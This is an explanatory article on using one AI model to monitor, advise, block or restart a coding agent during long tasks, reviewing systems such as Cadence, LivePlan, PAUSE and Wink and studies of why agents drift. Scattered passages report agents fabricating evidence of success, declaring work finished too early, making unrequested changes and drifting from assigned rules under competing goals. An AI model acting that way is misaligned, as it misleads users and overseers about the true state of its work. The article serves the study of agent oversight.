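# Using one AI model to monitor, correct and restart another on long coding tasks

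## What is a supervision loop, and what are its parts?

A coding agent is a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands, working step by step until it reaches the end of a task. Developers use coding agents to fix bugs, add features and port programs from one language to another. Usually one model works alone in one continuous session, an arrangement called single-stream use. On tasks that take hours, some developers add a second model that reads the first one's work as it proceeds and intervenes when the work goes wrong. The first model is the worker and the second is the monitor, which some sources call a supervisor, observer, overseer or judge. The monitor repeatedly inspects the work and decides whether to intervene, and this cycle is the supervision loop.

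Sheridan's framework of human supervisory control describes how a person oversees an aircraft autopilot or an industrial robot in five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. A supervision loop automates the monitoring and intervening. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to people who supervise coding agents, and reports public developer discussions in which people pass part of this supervisory work to other agents.

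### The worker's inner loop

Every coding agent already contains a loop. The model reads its instructions and the record so far, requests a tool call such as opening a file, receives the result and produces its next request. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, divides this loop into three overlapping phases: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. A model only produces text, so an ordinary program called the harness runs the tool calls, stores the record and starts or ends sessions. The harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex also manages how much text the model receives, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026).

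The record of a run is its trajectory. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Cadence*, write it as a sequence of steps, each made up of a thought *t* (the worker's reasoning), an action *a* (the tool call) and an observation *o* (the result):

τ = ⟨(t₁, a₁, o₁), (t₂, a₂, o₂), …, (tₙ, aₙ, oₙ)⟩

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words and also the unit in which providers bill. A model's context is the text it can read when it produces its next step. Each model has a limit, called the context window, which covers both what it reads and what it writes. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that the input grows with the conversation, and that an agent making hundreds of tool calls could use up the window. A large program doesn't fit in the window even at the start. The Python projects in the *SWE-bench* benchmark (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) average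 438,000 lines of code, so a worker's context holds only the parts it has opened.

In an invented example, an online shop charges some customers a cent too much when they use a discount code. The bug is in pricing.py, which rounds the discount too early. The worker opens pricing.py at step 3 and moves on. At step 6 it opens invoice.py, which prints the total, and settles on that file as the source of the error. It edits invoice.py at steps 7, 10 and 13 and runs the tests after each edit, but the same test keeps failing. At step 16 it proposes a fourth edit to invoice.py.

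In single-stream use, nothing outside the model checks that edit. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary session ends when Claude, the company's model, judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. The model therefore judges whether the work is finished using the same reasoning that chose the wrong file.

### One cycle of supervision

Suppose a monitor like the one Wang and colleagues built is due to inspect the shop run at step 16. The worker proposes its fourth edit. The harness holds the edit back and sends the monitor the bug report, the monitor's own recent guidance, the steps since the last inspection and the proposed edit. The monitor's prompt allows two verdicts. "Advisory" applies if the run is on track or shows only minor deviations. "Replacement" applies if the worker is stuck, is repeating a failed approach or is about to make matters worse. Three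 failed edits to one file warrant "replacement", so the harness discards the fourth, adds the monitor's guidance to the worker's context and has the worker redo step 16.

The last step of the loop is to decide when to inspect next. The inspection interval, the number of worker steps between inspections, grows by a fixed amount after each advisory verdict, up to a maximum, and returns to its starting value after a replacement. Both verdicts include written guidance, so in this design the worker receives a message at every inspection, even when the run is healthy. Other designs add nothing to the worker's context unless the monitor finds a fault.

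### What the monitor reads, when it looks and whether the worker waits

A monitor that reads only recent steps uses less compute, but it can miss the decisive clue. If the shop's monitor receives steps 11 to 16, it can tell the worker to leave invoice.py alone. It cannot point to the rounding line in pricing.py, because the worker read that file at step 3. LivePlan, the system in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), has this limit. It gives its advising model the bug report, the steps since the last advice, that earlier advice and a stock hint. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built and tested at Meta that instead passes on the whole trajectory up to the moment of inspection.

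Neither kind of record is the same as the code. In *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the second model has no tools and no access to the worker's files, so it receives only the code and test results that the worker displayed. A monitor with tools could open pricing.py itself. Liu and colleagues concede that reliable judging may require this, at a substantially higher cost. In experiments, the monitor must also not have the benchmark's hidden tests or reference solutions, because it would then be passing on the answer to the worker. Patel and colleagues withhold both from the second model.

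The simplest schedule is a fixed interval. Nanda and colleagues start an inspection every *k* steps. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) runs its monitor every 30 seconds by default, and also at key events. With an interval of five steps, the shop's monitor would inspect the work at steps 5, 10 and 15, and the first inspection would come before the worker had edited anything.

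Liu and colleagues use rules to decide when the advising model runs. An ordinary program sorts the worker's steps into phases and checks them for ten patterns, such as editing before locating the bug, cycling through the same actions and staying too long in one phase. The advising model runs only when a pattern appears, and a waiting period limits how often. In the shop example, the repeated edits could trigger such a rule, but a single neat edit to the wrong file might not. Patel and colleagues object to rules for this reason, because an orderly run can still be preparing an ineffective change. Their own trigger is the worker's first request to edit the program's source code, regardless of what came before. In 476 recorded runs of one model that contained such a request, the first came at a median of 60% of the way through the run. In the shop example, it comes at step 7, before the first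 mistaken edit is made.

A monitor can also wait until the worker claims to have finished. In an article on "loop engineering", Addy Osmani describes Claude Code's /goal command, which has a separate small model check after every turn whether a condition written by the user holds, such as all tests in a folder passing. This would catch a worker that said it had fixed the cent error while the test still failed, but not one that kept editing invoice.py without claiming success.

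A monitor that makes the worker wait for its verdict can prevent a step, but each check delays the work. Nanda and colleagues instead run their monitor alongside the worker, because developers expect prompt responses, and the harness inserts advice whenever it arrives. An inspection that begins at step 10 might therefore deliver its advice too late to prevent an edit at step 13.

| System | What the monitor reads | When it looks | Does the worker wait? | What it may do |
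|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence (Wang and colleagues) | Steps since the last look and the pending step | At an interval that lengthens or resets | Yes | Advise, replace |
| LivePlan (Liu and colleagues) | Steps since the last advice | When a rule fires | Yes | Advise, replace |
| PAUSE (Patel and colleagues) | The record before the first source-code edit | At that edit | Yes | Block the edit and supply a plan, once |
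| Wink (Nanda and colleagues) | The whole trajectory so far | Every *k* steps | No | Advise |
| SICA (Robeyns and colleagues) | A shortened log of all agents' messages and tool calls | Every 30 seconds or at key events | No | Advise, stop |

### What the monitor may do

Advisory guidance is the mildest intervention. The worker's fourth edit to invoice.py runs, and then the worker gets a message saying that the same test has failed after every change to this file and advising it to look for the place where the program computes the total. The worker may act on the message or ignore it, and the useless edit stays in the code until something removes it. Liu and colleagues reserve advice without blocking for behaviour that may have a good reason, such as a long search through the code for a bug that touches several files.

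Replacement stops the fourth edit from running, but the three earlier ones remain. Liu and colleagues block steps that skip a necessary phase, such as submitting a repair without testing it, and they limit consecutive blocks so that the run cannot stall. After a block, the worker still chooses its own next step. In PAUSE, it may even propose another edit to the same file. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which concerns simulated office tasks rather than coding, has a stricter variant. Its monitor may substitute its own action before an irreversible one, but only once per run, and it cannot send the worker a message. In the shop example, this monitor would open pricing.py instead of letting the fourth edit run, and the worker would continue from what the file contained.

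A rollback falls between replacement and a new start. The rule-based monitor in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) rolls the trajectory back and adds a message identifying the problem. If the harness returned the shop run to step 6 and also restored the files, the three bad edits would be gone, but the worker would keep the information it had gathered before them.

A restart ends the session and opens another. In a cold restart, the new worker receives only the bug report and the original code. It does not inherit the fixation on invoice.py, but it has no warning against it either and may make the same choice again. A restart with saved state hands over code, notes or test results, here perhaps a line recording that three edits to invoice.py left the failing test unchanged. If the line instead recorded a wrong diagnosis, that the fault must lie in how the invoice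 prints, the new worker would inherit that too. Loops that run for days depend on such notes because, as Osmani puts it, the model forgets everything between runs. The harness switches the sessions. *The Coming Loop*, an essay by a programmer with reservations about the practice, describes harnesses that, when a worker stops, continue the session, inject a message, open a fresh session with altered context or send the task to another machine.

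The monitor may also stop the run permanently. Robeyns and colleagues let their monitor cancel a worker that has strayed too far or appears stuck. If the monitor cancels the worker editing invoice.py, the shop still overcharges by a cent, but it doesn't pay for any more edits to the file.

The last resort is to ask a person. In the loop that Osmani describes, anything the agents cannot handle goes to an inbox that he reads. The shop's developer would find the failing test there, with a list of the attempted edits. This takes up human time, which the loop was meant to save, but some questions need a person. If the bug report leaves open whether the shop should round a discount up or down, that is a business decision, and a stronger monitor would only make a more fluent guess.

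### Delegation, tests and timeouts

Two other arrangements resemble supervision, and the system of Robeyns and colleagues uses both alongside its monitor. The first is delegation, in which a main agent splits up the task and gives the parts to sub-agents, each of which works in its own context and returns a result. The main agent reads that result, whereas a monitor reads the work that leads to it. If a planner in the shop assigned a sub-agent to correct the rounding in invoice.py, the sub-agent could do exactly that and still leave the bug in place. Delegation and supervision can be combined. In the system of Robeyns and colleagues, the monitor follows both the main agent and its sub-agents and can send a message to any of them.

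The second is the plain program check. In their benchmark runs, Robeyns and colleagues cancel any agent after 300 seconds, however close it is to a solution. A test suite provides more information. In the shop example, it showed that the total was still a cent off, but getting that result three times did not lead the worker to another file. A monitor can compare the failures with the worker's reasoning and identify the assumption behind them. But it can also misjudge a run that is going well, so Liu and colleagues use fixed rules to detect trouble and call a model only for advice. Their design is a borderline case, since it becomes a program check when they remove the advising model and send only stock messages. PAUSE is also borderline, because it intervenes at most once in a run and so barely forms a loop.

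### SWE-bench

Most experiments on supervision loops use SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks that Jimenez and colleagues drew from problem reports in 12 Python projects. A worker resolves a task if its change makes certain failing tests pass and breaks none of the others, and it can't see any of these tests. Its resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves. Experiments also often use two smaller sets. Lite has 300 tasks that are more self-contained, and Verified has 500 that software developers screened for clear descriptions and fair tests, as described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on Verified for two reasons, given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that 59.4% had defective tests or descriptions. It also found that the leading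 models it examined had seen some of the solutions in training.

That leak could distort a comparison between supervised and single-stream runs, because a monitor that saw a published fix in training could pass it to the worker as advice.

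## Why do coding agents drift off course on long tasks?

A long task gives a worker more chances to make a mistake that ruins the run. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, put this into a formula: if each step succeeds with probability *p*, a run of *t* steps succeeds with probability *p*ᵗ. With a 1% risk of a fatal error at each step, a run of 400 steps rarely succeeds:

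0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018, or 1.8%

If a monitor catches and repairs four in five of these errors, the risk per step falls to 0.2%:

0.998⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.449, or about 45%

The chance of success drops to one half after ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps. The repairs raise that number from 69 to about 346, so tasks can be five times as long with the same chance of success.

The formula assumes that the risk never changes and that the worker never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues adopt both assumptions only for illustration, and neither holds in real runs. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs by seven models from 2025 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In 71% of the successful runs, the worker recovered from at least one error. In the 1,184 failed runs, the error that determined the failure came at a median of step 7, while the median failed run lasted 27 steps.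 A constant risk would put that error near the middle of the run, so the early steps seem to be the most dangerous.

Risk also differs between tasks. Suppose that half of a set of 400-step tasks have a 0.2% risk of failure per step and the other half have 1.8%. The average risk is still 1%, but about 22% of the runs succeed, nearly all of them in the easier half. Using a single average can therefore understate the chance that a long run succeeds. It can also overstate that chance, because several mechanisms raise the risk as a run goes on.

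### Instructions lose influence

A worker usually receives its rules at the start of a session, and thousands of lines of code and test output then follow. Models tend to use material in the middle of a long context less well than material at either end. One explanation is that a model's attention, the mechanism that weighs each part of the text, spreads over more material as the context grows.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested this with a deliberately trivial rule. The rule, placed in a file that Claude Code reads at the start of each session, was to open every new or changed function (a named block of code) with the comment "@tracked". Without the file, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions. Across 1,650 sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the odds that the worker added the comment were 5.6% lower with each further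 function in a session. At that rate, a worker that complied 90% of the time at first would comply about 79% of the time fifteen functions later.

The decline was uneven, however. Much of it came within the first three or four functions, and it appeared in only two of the three tasks that required many functions. McMillan also had not planned to look for it. The change was in the same direction on a second codebase and on Claude Opus 4.6, so there is some evidence of the effect in 2026 models. Neither the length of the instruction file, from 25 to 500 lines, nor the position of the rule within it made a detectable difference. That counts against the idea that any extra text around a rule weakens it, although 500 lines fill only a small part of a context window.

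Some lapses have nothing to do with fading. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction files from real projects with the code that agents then produced. The agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those they followed consistently and those they never followed. If a worker has ignored a rule since its first step, the length of the run can't be the reason.

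### Errors make further errors likelier

Sinha and colleagues isolated this effect with a task that needs almost no skill. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn, the model got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

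To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied the share that were wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect when the earlier answers were correct, so length alone hardly affected their accuracy, but wrong earlier answers still lowered it. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

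The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Many coding agents now run on models of this kind, so the running-sum experiment may overstate the danger for them. The experiment is also very different from programming, so Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks. They estimated that between 20% and 48% of these failures resembled self-conditioning, but caution that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

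An agent may do worse on a retry if its failed attempt is still in the context. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this situation. In the fitted version, the error rate per step is 7.1 times as high on the second attempt as on the first. If the first rate were 1%, a 20-step retry would succeed 23% of the time, compared with 82% if the rate had not risen. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested small code models and found that those with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters did worse when they saw their own failed program than when they simply tried again. Their new programs stuck closely to the old ones. At 7 billion parameters, the disadvantage had shrunk to a statistical tie, so the experiment supports the direction of Yang's result but not its generality.

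In coding, unlike in a running sum, a worker's own edits can make its earlier observations out of date, as *StateTape* (2026) describes. In the shop example, the worker reads invoice.py at step 6 and edits it at step 7, but the old copy stays in the context, so the worker can reason correctly from code that no longer exists.

Errors do not always multiply, though. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had recovered from one error without help went on to recover from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but from only 47.5% of errors of a different type. A mistake followed by its correction may serve as a useful example for the agent. Some of the difference could also arise because the types of error an agent has already fixed are easier to fix.

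### Other goals compete with the assigned one

A worker can also drift from instructions it still remembers. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave agents a simulated investment fund and a goal, such as maximising profit. The agents then received news articles and emails containing arguments for a rival goal, such as cutting carbon emissions, but no orders to change goals. A drift score of 0 meant the agent invested as it did without this pressure, and 1 meant the greatest possible departure. With a plainly worded profit goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93.

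In a second test, the agents first had to pursue the rival goal for a while and then return to their own. The longer they pursued the rival goal, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a purchase that counted as drift in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell old holdings. To test whether length alone caused the drift, the researchers replaced the rival-goal phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift vanished. When they instead replaced the agent's past replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of replies. The agents seem to have been copying their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

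Newer models can continue another model's drift even when they resist drifting themselves. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test, and every model except the old GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift over 30 rounds. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on in the wrong direction. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but struggled to get back to it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the tests. A stronger worker that takes over a weaker one's session could therefore inherit its drift.

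Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents drift from their instructions in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. Each agent handled 12 requests in a row under a standing rule, in code containing comments that opposed the rule. In one test, the rule was to reuse a stored login check in a payment service because this was faster, and the comments warned about security. By the ninth request, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in every run, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, GPT-5 mini hardly drifted. It broke the rule mainly when the comments appealed to a value that its training had presumably reinforced.

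Each of these coding tests used a small codebase and only ten runs per model, and the rules forced the model to choose between two extremes. The newest models in the three goal-drift studies date from 2025, so the studies don't show how 2026 models behave under the same pressure.

### The worker repeats a failed action

Some workers get stuck even when no other goal competes with the task. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that, in tests across several domains, an unnamed model made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row in 12.4% of its samples. Part of the cause is a tendency that language models had before they were used as agents. The more often a sentence appears in a model's context, the more likely the model is to produce it again, and *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a similar effect in the tool calls of small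 models. Forgetting doesn't fully explain the loops, because *DeLoop* (2026) finds that they persist even with summaries designed to preserve the list of past actions.

Exact repeats are the easiest to spot. The worker in the shop example writes a different edit each time but always assumes that the fault is in invoice.py. Zhao and colleagues measured both patterns in failed runs, after the point where they no longer saw any recovery. In 15% of the runs, the worker mostly repeated the same approach, which used up 29% of all the wasted steps. In another 24%, it mostly tried to fix the wrong problem, which used up 39%. Wrong diagnoses wasted more steps in total because each new repair looks reasonable by itself.

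### The worker claims success too early

A worker may stop because it mistakes a completed action for a correct result. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, examined 1,350 runs in which agents filled in a plan by looking up values with tools. The agents declared 1,074 of the runs finished, but in 393 of these (37%) the plan contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as set. The confirmation meant only that the tool had stored the value. Likewise, the shop's worker gets a success message whenever it saves invoice.py, even if the invoice still charges the customer a cent too much.

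Models from 2026 also have this problem on very long programming tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) sorts 526 failures by cause. GPT-5.5 had the highest share of premature stops (15% of its failures), and Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest share of poor checking of its own work (20%). In most failures (73% overall), the main cause was instead that the agent ran out of time or submitted code that did not work. But 524 of the 526 runs showed some weakness in testing, so better checks might have exposed the defect before the agent submitted its work.

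A false claim can also be a reaction to failure. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated evidence of success, such as made-up results, in 26% of failed runs. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point after which the researchers saw no recovery. In those cases the fabrication did not ruin the run, but it could hide the failure from the user.

### Summaries drop details

When a context window is nearly full, the harness usually has the model write a summary, then continues in a fresh context that begins with that summary. Developers call this compaction. *KVMem* (2026) explains that the model must choose what to keep before it is clear what later steps will need. Two different histories can lead to the same summary, and the worker then can't tell which one produced it. If the shop's worker summarised its work after step 13, it might well leave out the rounding line in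 pricing.py, which had seemed irrelevant at step 3.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured what summaries leave out. In one of their benchmarks, agents rebuild a program they can run but whose source code they can't read. The prompt contains three rules against cheating, including a ban on using the internet. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In records of real sessions between developers and agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

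The benchmark scores barely reflected these losses. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 performed about equally well whether the harness summarised after 160,000 tokens or after 380,000. The older GPT-5.3-Codex was an exception on a benchmark in which agents reproduce research papers, where its score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 with the earliest summaries. Salle and colleagues attribute the general pattern to where the information is stored. An agent can reread its code from the disk, but it can't recover a rule that appeared only in the conversation once a summary has dropped it. A worker can therefore pass every test while violating the conditions the user set for the run.

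Performance was worse in *CompAct-Bench* (2026), which takes runs that had succeeded, compresses their context partway through and has a model finish the task. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model, completed 68.5% of the tasks, and the average was 56.7%. Some of the failures may be due to chance, since an agent that succeeds once won't necessarily succeed again. The tasks also include information seeking, where an agent may have fewer files of its own to reread than in programming.

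### Which remedy fits which cause

A reminder suits a worker that would follow a rule if it could see it. This covers rules that a summary deleted and perhaps rules that have faded, although McMillan's experiment did not include reminders. *Governance Decay* (2026) separates these two losses, which matters because a monitor can restore a deleted rule only if it still has the original instructions. According to Zhao and colleagues, 14.9% of decisive errors arose because the worker ignored or forgot a stated requirement. Emphasis can also help. In the trading simulation of Arike and colleagues, an explicit order to ignore the rival goal significantly reduced drift under pressure in all four models, but it was not enough when an agent had to break with a long pattern of its own behaviour. Repetition also seems hard to correct with instructions, since *Feedback That Backfires* reports no benefit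 from telling small models not to repeat a failed call.

A clean context is the more natural remedy when the record misleads the worker. Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy on the running sum by showing the model only its most recent turns, while prompts to check its earlier answers gave mixed results. But a running sum has no files that could stay broken after the context is cleared. Pakhomov and colleagues tested a case where mistakes have lasting effects, using two 2026 models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They stopped runs after an agent had stored a wrong value, edited the record and let one of the two models continue. When the record falsely showed that the agent had stored the right value, the model got 44% of the next few values right, compared with 50% when the record was left alone. Adding an accurate note that named the mistake and gave the correct value raised the figure to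 66%, compared with 51% for a note of the same length with no information. Removing an error from the worker's context is therefore risky if the error stays in the code.

Other failures happen because the worker lacks information. Zhao and colleagues trace 24.0% of decisive errors to missing knowledge, for example of a tool. Neither a reminder nor a fresh session supplies that knowledge, so the monitor must know more than the worker or be able to look it up. The largest group, at 30.7%, consists of assumptions that the worker never checked. In one run, a command to enter the project's folder failed without an error message, and the worker built an entire website in the wrong place before it found out at step 23. A single command to show the current folder would have revealed the mistake without a cleverer adviser, just as an independent test can show whether a worker that claims to be finished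 really is. Another 8.8% of decisive errors came from obstacles in the environment, which advice alone may not remove.

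## How does a monitor correct a worker while it runs?

The simplest way to correct a worker during a run is to have a second model review its work every few steps. Gandhi, Tsay and colleagues built SWE-PRM to do this in 2025. It is named after process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a run. SWE-PRM's monitor reads a window of recent steps, compares them with a list of known inefficiencies and writes feedback for the worker. According to Nanda and colleagues, the list includes redundant exploration, loops of tool calls and failure to stop.

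When a monitor gives advice at fixed intervals, the timing doesn't depend on what the worker is doing. Liu and colleagues had no runnable copy of SWE-PRM, so they built a similar monitor that advised the worker every five steps, and they traced one of its failures. After step 5, the monitor told the worker to keep looking for the faulty file. At step 10, the worker opened the exact place that needed repair, but the monitor wrongly concluded that the worker had not found it and told it to keep exploring. The worker did so for five more steps. The monitor suggested a repair after step 15, but by then the worker had decided to finish, and it submitted its work without fixing the bug. The advice at step 10 may have been worse than none, since the worker had already opened the faulty code.

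### Advice that arrives while the worker continues

Wink, the system that Nanda and colleagues built at Meta, also inspects the worker at fixed intervals, but the worker never waits for the inspection. It runs inside a code-editor extension that thousands of developers use. To decide what the monitor should look for, the team read hundreds of sessions that developers had marked "Dislike" and sorted the faults into three classes. In specification drift, the worker doesn't follow instructions or makes changes nobody asked for. Reasoning problems are mostly loops, such as three or more similar tool calls in a row. In tool call failures, the worker keeps calling tools with the wrong arguments or calling tools that don't exist.

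The team then had models classify about 42,800 sessions from five weeks of use. The models found at least one of the faults in 29.2% of the sessions. The worker failed to follow instructions in 15.95%, had trouble with tool calls in 14.02%, made unrequested changes in 6.62% and looped in 5.21%. These shares add up to more than 29.2% because some sessions had several faults. The team aimed for a precision of at least 80%, the share of flagged sessions that really contained the fault.

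Only some of these faults were less common with a stronger worker. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 13.19% of sessions, compared with 18.69% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and made unrequested changes in 5.2%, compared with 6.55%. But Opus looped more often (3.59% against 2.18%), and the two models had nearly the same rate of tool call failures (11.08% and 10.99%). If developers gave the two models different kinds of task, that could explain part of these differences.

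When the monitor finds a fault, the harness adds a short list of dos and don'ts to the worker's context, which the developer doesn't see. In one session, a developer had asked for a particular review tool in its thorough mode, but the worker started reading the code itself. The harness added a message with the tool's name and settings, and the worker then ran the tool.

Nanda and colleagues examined 10,554 sessions in which Wink had intervened. According to a model used as a judge, the worker recovered in 90.9% of the sessions with one intervention and in 79.1% of those with several. A worker counted as recovered if the fault did not return in the next 15 steps and the worker made clear progress. These are not rates of task success, because a worker could recover from a loop and still deliver wrong code. The judge's precision was 85.7% on the tens of verdicts that the team checked by hand.

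The grouping of sessions also favours the higher figure. If the first message fails and the fault returns, Wink is likely to intervene again, which moves the session into the group with several interventions. The recovery rate for both groups together is 84.9%. Neither group has a control, and the team noticed that some workers had already recovered before the delayed advice reached them. The gap between the groups was widest for reasoning problems, where recovery fell from 94.3% with one intervention to 73.8% with several. A loop that continues after the first message therefore seems hard to break with another.

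A separate "shadow" test does have a control. In one randomly chosen set of live sessions, the monitor looked for faults every five steps but sent no advice, and it found a fault at 18.61% of inspections. In another set it also sent advice, and the rate was 15.14%, about a fifth lower. Nanda and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.00003 that chance would produce such a difference, but they treat every inspection as independent. Sessions averaged more than five inspections each, and a worker that is stuck at one inspection may well be stuck at the next, so the evidence is weaker than this probability suggests.

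The most reliable results come from a 15-day A/B test in which half of the live traffic had Wink. With Wink, tokens per session fell by 5.3%, developers stepped in 4.2% less often, and the tool call failure rate fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. Sessions also ran 4.3% faster, but that difference could be due to chance. These averages include the many sessions in which Wink found nothing to correct, so its effect may be larger in the sessions where it did intervene. The measures don't rely on a model's judgment, but they also don't show whether the code was correct, since a worker that gives up sooner uses fewer tokens too.

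### Rules that decide when to advise

Liu and colleagues attribute failures like the one at step 10 to asking one model both to judge a run and to advise on it. They argue that such a model tends to find a problem even where there is none. LivePlan therefore uses an ordinary program to judge the run. One of the program's rules treats seven consecutive steps in the same phase, such as searching or testing, as stagnation. The team chose this threshold from unaided runs, in which the longest such stretch averaged 5.64 steps when the worker solved the task and 7.61 when it failed. LivePlan waits at least five steps between calls to the advising model and blocks at most five proposed steps in a row.

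Liu and colleagues tested LivePlan in the SWE-agent harness on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose designers tried to keep its solutions out of training data. GPT-5.2-Codex advised the first two workers in the table, and MiniMax M3 advised the third. The stock messages come from LivePlan's rules without its advising model, and the periodic adviser is the imitation of SWE-PRM.

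| Worker | Alone | Stock messages | Adviser every 5 steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

LivePlan also raised the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified, by 11.2, 10.6 and 5.0 points for the same three workers. The advising model cost one to six cents per task, but some workers also ran longer. DeepSeek-V3's cost on SWE-bench Pro rose from 5 to 15 cents per task, partly because LivePlan stopped it from skipping its tests.

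LivePlan did better than periodic advice mainly because it caused fewer failures on tasks that the worker had solved alone. Across the three workers on SWE-bench Pro, periodic advice led workers to solve 99 tasks they had failed alone, but to fail 44 they had solved. With LivePlan, those figures were 92 and 11. On one task, the unaided worker wrote an incomplete repair, struggled with its own test scripts and gave up at step 55. With LivePlan, a rule detected the long testing phase at step 22, and the advising model told the worker to leave the scripts and correct the main logic. The worker submitted a successful repair at step 33.

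The imitation may understate how well SWE-PRM works, because it gave advice on a schedule, whereas SWE-PRM, according to Patel and colleagues, gives guidance only after it detects a problem. Chance also affected the results. When Liu and colleagues ran the unaided workers twice, each worker had the same outcome both times on only 80% to 88% of tasks. On those tasks, LivePlan's gains were 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4 points, down from 12.3, 15.2 and 5.5 on the full set. Liu and colleagues call the two sets of gains comparable, but the smaller ones are lower by more than a third. Some of the extra gain on the full set may be real, since a little advice could change the outcome of a task whose result varies between runs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, LivePlan's lead over the periodic adviser on the tasks with matching outcomes was only one task, 40 against 39 out of 213.

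Rules can also miss a failure completely. Wang and colleagues ran LivePlan on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, and no rule fired in 35 of its 152 failed runs. The workers in these runs had changed the wrong code, used faulty logic or repaired only part of the problem, without skipping a phase or getting stuck in a loop.

PAUSE can catch such a run because it supplies a plan at the first source-code edit, whether or not anything looks wrong. Patel and colleagues compared it with LivePlan, using Qwen3-Coder as the worker and GPT-5.6 Sol as the planning model. PAUSE improved resolution by 3.2% on SWE-bench Verified and by 3.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages, and its planning model cost about as much as LivePlan's adviser. It also performed about as well as the periodic monitor of Robeyns and colleagues, at 11% to 15% of the cost. One well-timed message can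 therefore match many periodic ones, at least on bug reports that need a single repair. When Patel and colleagues moved the intervention earlier, the planning model had too little of the worker's investigation to base a plan on. When they moved it later, the plan had to undo changes that the worker had already built on.

### An inspection interval that adapts

Cadence goes back to using a model as the judge but varies the number of steps between checks. By default, the interval starts at 5 steps, grows by 2 at a time and never exceeds 20.

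The first inspection comes at step 5. If the verdict is "advisory", the interval grows to 7, so the second inspection comes at step 12. Another advisory verdict makes the interval 9, and the third inspection comes at step 21. If that verdict is also advisory, the interval grows to 11 and the next inspection comes at step 32. If it is "replacement", the interval returns to 5 and the next inspection comes at step 26.

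If the monitor waits longer between inspections because a run looks healthy, it risks missing problems that start in the meantime. In the shop example, the inspection at step 12 would come after two failed edits to invoice.py. If the monitor treated them as a minor lapse, it would not inspect again until step 21, after the edits at steps 13 and 16 had run.

Wang and colleagues based this design on a trial of fixed intervals. GPT-5-mini, working alone, had solved 145 of the 300 Lite tasks and failed 155. They ran it again on all 300 with GPT-5.2 as the monitor. The worker solved 23.9% of the tasks it had previously failed when the monitor checked every 3 steps, compared with 14.2% when it checked every 15. At every interval, the worker again solved at least 88.3% of the tasks it had solved before. Wang and colleagues conclude that only troubled runs need frequent inspection. A second run without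 a monitor would probably also solve some of the failed tasks and fail some of the solved ones, so not all of these changes can be attributed to the monitor. The difference between the 3-step and 15-step results is better evidence of its effect, because chance should affect both alike.

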